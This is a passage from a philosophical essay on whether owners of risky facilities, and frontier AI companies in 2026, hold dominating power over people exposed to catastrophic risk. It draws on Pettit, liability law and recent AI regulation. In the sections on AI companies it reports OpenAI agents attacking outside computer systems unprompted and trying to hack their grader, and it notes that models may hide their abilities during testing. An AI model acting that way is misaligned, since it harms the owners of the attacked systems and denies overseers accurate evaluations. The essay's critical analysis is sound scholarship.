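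Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people may remain dominated even after they receive compensation. Suppose the owner would save $5 million a year by burning dirtier fuel but would have to pay the residents $2 million for the extra risk. He would burn it, and the residents would be richer but just as dependent on his decisions. If he had to pay $8 million, he would lose money by switching, so the payment would work as a penalty, but only because someone else had set it and could make him pay.

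Liability doesn't stop the owner from acting, but it means he may have to pay for the harm he causes. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a serious accident, *q* the probability that the victims then sue successfully, *L* their losses and *A* everything the owner has. Each year he can expect to pay

*p* × *q* × min(*L*, *A*),

since nobody can collect more than he owns. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost the victims $5 billion, but the owner has only $50 million. Even if they were certain to win, he could expect to pay 0.001 × $50 million = $50,000 a year, although their expected losses are $5 million. He would save money by refusing to install a $100,000-a-year safety system that prevented the accident altogether.

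If the accident would kill everyone, *q* is zero, because no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay. The owner's expected payment would then be zero however probable the accident was. The prospect of a lawsuit would give him no reason to prevent it, so as far as liability is concerned, he could impose a risk of extinction with impunity.

He would die too, which gives him a reason to be careful. But no one imposes this on him as a penalty, and he doesn't have to answer to anyone for how much weight he gives the risk to himself. Häggström's taxi driver suggested the jump even though he would also die if it failed.

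Liability for smaller accidents may help indirectly, because the same carelessness might cause both small accidents and a catastrophe, but it does not help if the catastrophe would happen in a completely different way. Compulsory insurance leaves the same gap, since an insurer that will never have to pay for an extinction has no reason to charge for the risk of one. Courts could instead make the owner pay for the risk itself, as Adar and Perry propose for near misses. But then someone would have to inspect the smelter and measure the danger before anything happened, which is most of what a licensing body does.

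A requirement to get permission first is the only one of the five that deals directly with acting at will. The owner can't light the furnace until a licensing body agrees, and that body can withdraw its agreement later. It matters a great deal who the body answers to. Arizona let Waymo test its vans without giving the residents a say, so from the O'Polkas' point of view, the permission came from another party they didn't control.

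The body also has to add up the risks it allows. Häggström warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's 2% separately to each new AI model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A regulator could keep to its limit every time and still make extinction more likely than not. Since nobody could contest a permission after extinction, people have to be able to contest each one before anyone acts on it.

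### People outside the country and people not yet born

Suppose the smelter stands on a border and the wind carries half its smoke abroad. A licensing body that answered only to voters at home would leave the people across the border with no control. Even if it gave their deaths the same weight as deaths at home, they would still depend on its willingness to do so.

In *Domination and Global Political Justice*, Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore describe such cases as domination across borders, which states, global companies and aid organizations can all practise. An aid organization, for example, may impose a badly designed programme without having to answer to the people the programme is meant to help. Some of the book's contributors hold that justice is first about who has the standing to make decisions, and only then about whether the decisions are correct. On this view, the two countries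 need a joint commission, or foreign residents need at least a right to challenge the smelter's licence before an impartial tribunal. If a risk threatens the whole world, everyone should have a share in controlling it. That is hard to arrange, because one vote per state would be unfair to people in large states, and one vote per person would let a few large states outvote the rest.

It is harder to hold people accountable for the risks they impose on future generations. People who will live in 200 years can't vote or bring a lawsuit today, and by the time they could complain, everyone responsible will be dead. If impunity means freedom from any penalty the victims could impose, present people have more impunity toward future people than a master has toward his slaves.

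But it is unclear that this is domination. Katz (2017), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, examines the claim that people now alive dominate future generations by causing climate change. He distinguishes an "outcome" conception of domination from a "relational" one and thinks both make sense when the two groups' lives never overlap, but only if we make different choices about definitions and values from those that Pettit and Lovett make. Beckman (2016), in *Power and future people's freedom*, argues that emitting greenhouse gases doesn't dominate future people, because being hurt by climate change is different from being subject to someone's power.

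The standard definition of domination is hard to apply to future people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neorepublicans tend to think that only agents can dominate or suffer domination, and people who don't exist yet aren't agents. Suppose a company buries poison in a container that will leak in 200 years. While its managers can still change their minds, the victims don't exist, so the managers have no power over them. By the time the victims exist, the managers will be dead, so the victims will never have to flatter them or guess their moods.

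Kumar's contractualism handles this case more easily, because the only question for it is whether the company breached a duty to the people it endangered. Republicans could appoint a guardian to speak for future people, and that might well protect them. But future people couldn't choose, instruct or dismiss the guardian, so they would have protection without control. People alive now depend less on a guardian's goodwill, and today's children will be able to question some of today's decision-makers when they grow up. If a catastrophe would prevent future people from ever existing, the complaint about power belongs to the people it would kill.

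### Who controls the regulator

A state with the power to close a smelter can also do much worse things. Kolodny doubts that republicans can stop the state itself from dominating people, because no citizen can turn its commands into commands she gives herself.

Pettit agrees that nobody can do this alone but thinks citizens can do enough together. He distinguishes three powers they have to take away from the state. The first is the power to keep people in the country against their will, which a constitutional right to leave removes. The second is the power to pick on particular people, which citizens can limit by requiring general laws and independent courts. The third is the power to choose whatever general laws it likes, which elections and contestation restrict.

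Kolodny replies that if the people can check the state, they can also stop checking it and let it act against someone they dislike. Pettit thinks this doesn't follow. Drivers together control whether they avoid collisions, because they all know the rules of the road and expect one another to follow them. They have no shared plan for attacking cyclists, or for all ignoring the rules at once. Citizens likewise have shared plans for voting a government out or challenging it in court, but none for leaving a neighbour unprotected from it.

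This works better against a sudden conspiracy than against ordinary indifference. The 30,000 people in the town can ignore the villagers below the reservoir without a plan, simply by staying at home when the villagers protest. Guillery similarly argues that a few citizens can resist the state only if many others help them, so their control depends on other people's willingness and isn't unconditioned. Dividing power among officials makes the state less likely to want to persecute someone, but enough officials acting together could still do it.

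Guillery compares a good state with an imaginary stateless society whose members are all morally perfect. Pettit thinks the weak in that society would still depend on the goodwill of the strong. Guillery answers that they could count on their neighbours to help them resist, which is all that citizens of a good state can count on. This is a strong objection to the claim that a state can free people completely from dependence on others, but a much weaker one to licensing smelters, because real owners aren't morally perfect, and Guillery allows that people may need a state for that reason.

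Kantians have a different reply. Gregory reports Ripstein's view that the state doesn't subject people to a private will if it acts for the public purpose of securing everyone's independence. Gregory objects that a slave owner could do the same, by interfering with his slaves only to stop them from attacking one another. Gregory thinks Kant required much more, namely that laws have the actual agreement of all voting citizens and also be laws that everyone could have agreed to. Since unanimity is unlikely, a majority may decide, but only because everyone who lives under a state is rationally committed to accepting majority rule, and in this sense even outvoted citizens have consented.

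This brings back the problem of the veto and then avoids it by relying on consent that nobody actually gave. A villager who voted against the reservoir is unlikely to feel less subject to the town's power when she learns that she was rationally committed to accepting the result. To the objection that the state could simply ignore its citizens' agreement, Gregory replies that it would then have no authority over them. But the state could still use the explosives without authority, just as the friend with the revolver had power over the sleeper without it. Pettit's reply leaves the villagers partly dependent on their fellow citizens, but he at least directs attention to the courts and elections that might actually stop the blasting.

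### The secret protector

Suppose an engineer has secretly gained access to the control systems of every large dam in her country and could open any of the gates. Ten million people live below these dams, and operators' mistakes used to give each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of drowning each year. She corrects the mistakes, which lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000, so about 100 people drown each year instead of 1,000. Nobody knows about her, and nobody could stop or punish her.

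If she makes people safer overall, she doesn't impose a risk on them in Maheshwari and Nyholm's sense, so by their argument she doesn't wrongfully expose anyone. But although people have much less to fear from the dams than before, she now dominates them on Pettit's definition, because she knows that she could drown them whenever she liked.

Whether she makes people safer also depends on how likely she is to turn against them. Suppose she could drown a million people if she did. She saves about 900 lives a year, so if the yearly chance of her turning is more than 900 in 1,000,000, or about 1 in 1,100, people are in more danger because of her. The actual chance may be far lower, but only she is in a position to guess it.

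Now suppose she installs a device that can only close a gate when too much water is coming through, and then destroys her own access. Nobody is in her power any longer, so on the domination account no wrong remains. Ripstein could still object that she used dams that weren't hers, like a napper who fixes the boiler before he leaves, and Oberdiek could object that she took a decision that belonged to other people.

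Gregory takes a harder example from Forst, in which a machine, perhaps an AI, always acts perfectly for the public purpose and its laws take effect without question. Gregory thinks the machine would dominate people. Pettit's definitions seem to imply different answers. Nobody controls the machine, so if it is an agent, it dominates people on his 2012 wording. But if its aims could never change, it is hard to see how it has the power to interfere "at will", as his 2026 wording requires. The 2012 wording fits people's likely complaint better, since they might reasonably want to be able to change their laws even if the laws were good.

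Suppose the engineer confessed and the government took over her work, but did it more slowly, so that 300 people drowned each year instead of 100. Accountability would then raise each person's annual risk of death by 1 in 50,000. Maheshwari and Nyholm think control over one's own exposure to risk can be valuable in itself as well as useful, and many people might accept this increase, especially since accountability would also protect them from the engineer. But 200 more people would drown each year, and control would be no use to them. If accountability meant going back to 1,000 deaths a year, it would be very hard to justify, for the same reason that it is better to live next to Beth's mellowed neighbour than under Anna's cliff.

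The people below the dams are the obvious ones to decide how much safety to give up for control, but they can't decide if they don't know about her. They might even keep her on, with an alarm that records what she does and a switch that locks her out. They would then be about as safe as before and no longer in her power. The dilemma remains if telling them would also show an attacker how to get in. She would then have to choose between keeping them in her power and putting them in greater danger, and the domination account gives no way to weigh one against the other.

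## How far a few AI companies hold dominating power over catastrophic risk

The engineer kept her power over the dams secret, but the companies that build the most capable AI models write openly about the dangers. Dario Amodei runs one of these frontier companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, which he thought could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

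Several writers object to such companies deciding for everyone else. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls building such a technology without the public's permission "a form of tyranny". Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, writes that "benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship", and republicans think the same about the kindly master. Häggström relies on consent instead, complaining that OpenAI has asked almost nobody for permission to risk their lives.

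Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's definition of domination to the AI algorithms behind advertising and social media. He argues that companies can use them to shape what people think and do, and to influence elections, without answering to the people affected. One of his examples is a man shopping for an engagement ring, who has to use a private browser so that targeted adverts don't give away the surprise. The earlier republican work he reviews deals with privacy, nudging and government by algorithm. Hamilton also argues that national regulators struggle to control companies that work across borders and change their products faster than legislators change the law. Putting people in danger is different from influencing them, but this difficulty arises in both cases.

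### Agents who know what they can do

Pettit counts companies as agents, and frontier AI companies clearly make decisions. Stanger reports that in April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners. She thinks the decision may well have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made it alone.

The danger, however, may come from AI that does things its makers never wanted. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. If a more capable swarm caused a catastrophe in a similar way, OpenAI would have lost control of its agents, as a drunk driver loses control of a car, rather than used its power over the victims.

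Like the friend with the revolver, the companies have the power to decide whether other people run a risk. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, that power is enough for domination.

Pettit also requires the agent to know about its power, and the companies have left little doubt that they do. Häggström points to the technical report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. In it, OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. Häggström compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists thought a nuclear test very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, recommended more work, and went ahead with it.

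Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to describing AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. This is a good reply to fatalism, but it strengthens the complaint about power. If careful companies can make the risk very small and careless ones can make it large, then other people's safety depends on how careful the companies decide to be.

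### How much they could endanger

A catastrophe that killed everyone would end every basic liberty, but it is uncertain whether the companies can cause one. Häggström puts the present risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages, though he grants that people can reasonably disagree about how soon AI will far surpass humans. Truthdig reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI killing everyone at 25% and Elon Musk at 20%. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases, and some people think the scenario is far-fetched.

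If the doubters are right, the companies are like Rowe's shooter with the blank. Someone might call them reckless, but they don't have the power over people that they think they have. So the dispute about the size of the risk is partly a dispute about whether the companies dominate anyone.

Smaller catastrophes are more plausible. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents carried out attacks, though they hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. New York's new AI safety law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute in certain ways to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A company whose models can already break into other people's computers is much closer to causing harm on that scale than to causing extinction.

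A company has power over others once it has a dangerous model running in its data centre, even if it never sells the model, but not when it merely might invent one in five years. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that the risks begin during development, because a model could escape or somebody could steal it. They also warn that companies may use their best systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. So Anthropic's decision not to release its model in April removed only some of the dangers.

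The companies also do most of the risk measurement. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's testing rules, from 2023, under which the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest rating became the model's overall rating, which determined what OpenAI could do with the model under its own rules. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever model might hide its abilities during testing. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

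For a republican, the more basic problem is that the people exposed to the risk cannot challenge the result. Even if the test were perfectly accurate, the company would still decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

### Promises, and a delay of six weeks

Anthropic both loosened and tightened its limits on itself in 2026. In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organizers of a later statement against the company cited this decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. He wanted time to improve security and alignment, roughly how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions.

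Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining looks at first like a kindly master's restraint. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that no incident prompted the pause and that the company acted "proactively". He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead, it would have given up almost half its lead.

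Anthropic also faced a lot of outside pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days later. But Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, so the timing doesn't show that the protests caused the delay.

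Whether Anthropic delayed out of kindness or gave in to pressure matters less than one might expect. Pressure checks a company's power only if it could make the company stop when it wanted to carry on, and it protects people from domination only if those people share control over the pressure. The protesters could not make Anthropic do anything. Its shareholders may have been able to, but most of the people exposed to the risk own no shares. The share price rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't mind this delay, but they might have pressed the company to carry on if a longer one had cost them money.

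Employees are a better example of a real check. Amodei writes that other companies often copy a safety practice once a few job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. A company that can't hire engineers can't train models, so its staff has some leverage over its decisions. That probably weakens the company's domination of other people a little, though the company chose these engineers and pays them.

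The decision in February is better evidence about Anthropic's power than the delay in November. If the company had only ever tightened its rules, its reputation might have prevented it from loosening them, but in February it showed that it could loosen them by withdrawing a commitment. The November essay contains another promise of this kind, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei may well be sincere, but the promise takes effect only if the company itself reaches that conclusion.

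Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, work inside the company with access like an employee's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts this will restrain the company. Banks have supervisors on their premises too, but only because governments require it. Karpf expects the evaluators either to be outmatched or to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. Another critic he quotes, S. E. Gyges, writes that METR has no authority over the company "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Evaluators could still make it harder to hide a danger, even if the company can send them away.

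In Anthropic's defence, Amodei wants laws that would take some of these decisions away from it. His proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a legal block on training models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. Karpf replies that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Even if he is right, such laws would leave Anthropic with less discretion than it has now. The public's complaint may in any case be against the legislators who haven't acted.

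According to Nolan, Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, is trying out a wait of only 14 days.

### What binds the companies now

Power is unchecked only if its holder can also use it with impunity, and in 2026 the companies had less impunity than before. In the United States, the laws written specifically for frontier AI come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws mostly require companies to explain their precautions.

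California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, before signing a narrower one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up provisions on safety and liability in SB 53 after the industry lobbied them. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover attacks by OpenAI's agents.

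New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to register, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, about 27,000 times the larger fine. The public may not learn much from the incident reports, because the state's public records law doesn't apply to them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state is still setting up enforcement. Its new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*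 (2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November.

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission could begin fining these companies in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would hurt a large company far more than New York's fines. But in early 2025 the EU abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI.

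The US government has relied mainly on the companies' cooperation. Stanger describes an executive order from June 2026 under which companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most powerful models. The tests are classified, so if the scheme restrains the companies at all, it does so through officials whose standards the public can't see.

Investigators have been more forceful. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and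 testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

Bonta's lawsuit is the best evidence that AI companies can't act with impunity, because a state is suing a company for endangering people in an incident that hurt no one. If he wins, other companies will have to expect penalties for near misses too. But he sued after the incident, and he answers to California's voters, although the danger extends far beyond them.

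A more ambitious lawsuit seeks to stop the companies in advance. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite what the companies' own leaders have said about the danger to humanity. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law.

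| Check | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on the companies' power |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Makes them disclose precautions and report some incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with fines of up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force; fines possible since August on the original timetable | Adds duties for the largest models, with fines linked to turnover |
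| US early-access scheme | Running since June, but voluntary | Lets officials look at models before release |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigating | Could lead to action under consumer protection law |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed on 15 November | Could penalize a company for endangering people |
| Public Citizen's suit | Filed on 12 November | Would block further development if it succeeded |
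| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced in September; not law | Would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development |

The companies therefore face penalties for lying about their precautions, and perhaps for carelessness. But no law in force requires them to get permission before training a model, so they can still decide to expose people to a catastrophic risk, and no one could penalize them if the catastrophe killed everyone.

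### No way out, and not much say

Nobody can move away from a global catastrophe the way a worker can sometimes leave a bad employer. Stanger writes that people who live inside the companies' systems have "no exit and no voice". By exit she means the ability to take their data to a rival company, which she thinks users should have. This would help someone who depends on a chatbot for her work, but neither switching companies nor giving up chatbots would make her any safer from a catastrophe.

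A say in the companies' decisions would matter more, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once recognized. According to Truthdig, he told The New Yorker in 2016 that the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. The elections never took place, and the board Truthdig describes consists mostly of current and former executives.

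Truthdig also argues that the public would probably vote to end the enterprise. It cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But people can worry about a technology without wanting to ban it, and they may change their minds when they look into the details. Stanger describes how Taiwan's government chose 447 citizens by lottery in 2024 to discuss fraudulent adverts made with AI. Many at first wanted to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms worked, but support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs. Within months the government used their conclusions in a new law.

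The Taiwanese example shows that ordinary people can help make rules for AI, but Taiwan was regulating adverts that its own citizens saw. It couldn't decide in the same way whether a company in San Francisco may train a model.

### Governments in reserve, and benefits for everyone

A government's ability to close any of the companies tomorrow does not by itself check their power, just as a parliament that could abolish slavery but hasn't leaves every master with his power. The companies' power is checked only if someone would actually stop one that was about to do something dangerous. Bonta sued about three months after announcing a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which is quick for a court case but would be far too slow to stop a catastrophe. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking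 tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

If the American government took control of the risk from the AI companies, most of the world's people would depend on the government's goodwill instead of the companies', because they have no vote in the United States.

The companies can also reply that people stand to gain from AI as well as lose. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. These benefits could justify some risk, and if development slows, people who are ill now might die before a cure arrives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the benefits don't show that a company should decide how much risk to take. Someone with a fatal disease may want to accept much more risk from AI than a healthy twenty-year-old with small children, and at present neither has any control over how much risk the companies take.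 The domination account doesn't determine how to balance their interests, but it can explain why both might object to leaving that to Anthropic.

### If one company stopped

The companies' most interesting defence is that none of them could end the danger alone. Amodei thinks that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If Anthropic closed, its rivals would keep developing AI. People may therefore not seem to be in Anthropic's power, since it couldn't make them safe even if it wanted to.

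The strength of this defence depends on how the risks combine. Suppose five companies each create an independent 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The total yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one company stopped, the risk would fall to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. With eight billion people alive, that is about 77 million fewer expected deaths a year. Each company therefore has enormous power over everyone, whatever the other four do. Similarly, a gunman in Schmidt's Wild West town can still shoot you, even though he can't make you safe by putting down his gun.

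Suppose instead that any company that builds a certain kind of model will cause the catastrophe, and that several companies are within a few months of each other in building one. If the leader stopped, that would delay the catastrophe by only a few months. No single company would have much power over whether it happened, though together they would have all of it.

Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* offers a way to describe the power of a few AI companies over catastrophic risk. Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream from a fisherman called Bart. Waste from either plant alone is harmless, but waste from both would poison the fish. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each demand $1,000 a month from Bart in return for holding back their waste. Neither could ruin him alone, so on Pettit's definition neither dominates him.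 Yet he has to pay one of them or lose his living, and his position would be the same if they had planned it together.

Jaarte concludes that people can dominate someone together without forming a single agent. They do so if they share a tendency to behave in a way that interferes with that person's basic liberties, and the person has no control over it. His main example is a government that gives up a tax rise because hundreds of investors, each acting alone, would move their money abroad.

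Frontier AI companies fit this description fairly well if what they are building is as dangerous as Häggström thinks. Each is inclined to keep training more capable models as long as its rivals do. Jaarte requires that the public be able to recognize the group, and New York's law defines it by revenue and computing power. He also requires that the dependence not be mutual, and ordinary people can't endanger the companies in return. Bart is in a better position than the public, because he only has to pay one of the two owners, while people who wanted to prevent this kind of catastrophe would have to stop every company.

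Jaarte also considers the objection that competition leaves investors no choice. He answers that interference is uncontrolled when the victim does not control it, even if whoever interferes has no reasonable alternative. This seems right, and it also applies to a company that would go bankrupt if it slowed down. He adds that a murderer is still a murderer if someone else would have killed the victim a second later. That is true, but it concerns responsibility for the death, not power over the victim beforehand.

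Jaarte's account covers only what a group is actually disposed to do. As Simpson argued, if the mere ability to act alike were enough for domination, almost any collection of people would dominate everyone else. Jaarte therefore gives up the idea that unused power can dominate when it belongs to an unorganized group. This limitation matters little for the AI race, since the companies are already training their models.

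Competition also probably leaves AI companies more choice than they suggest. Anthropic found that it could wait six weeks. A leading company also affects how fast the others go. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. The law doesn't accept that a practice is reasonable just because everyone in the industry follows it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

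The companies could end the race by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei's September plan includes such limits, with help from governments. In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the one that Wall Street firms fund to regulate themselves. Stanger is sceptical because Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its content decisions, but Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it.

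None of the rival companies could end the danger alone. An agreement among them might make everyone much safer, but it would also let them decide together how much danger everyone faced. If they could also relax the agreement whenever they liked, people would have more reason to complain about the companies' power, even though they would have less reason to fear a catastrophe.
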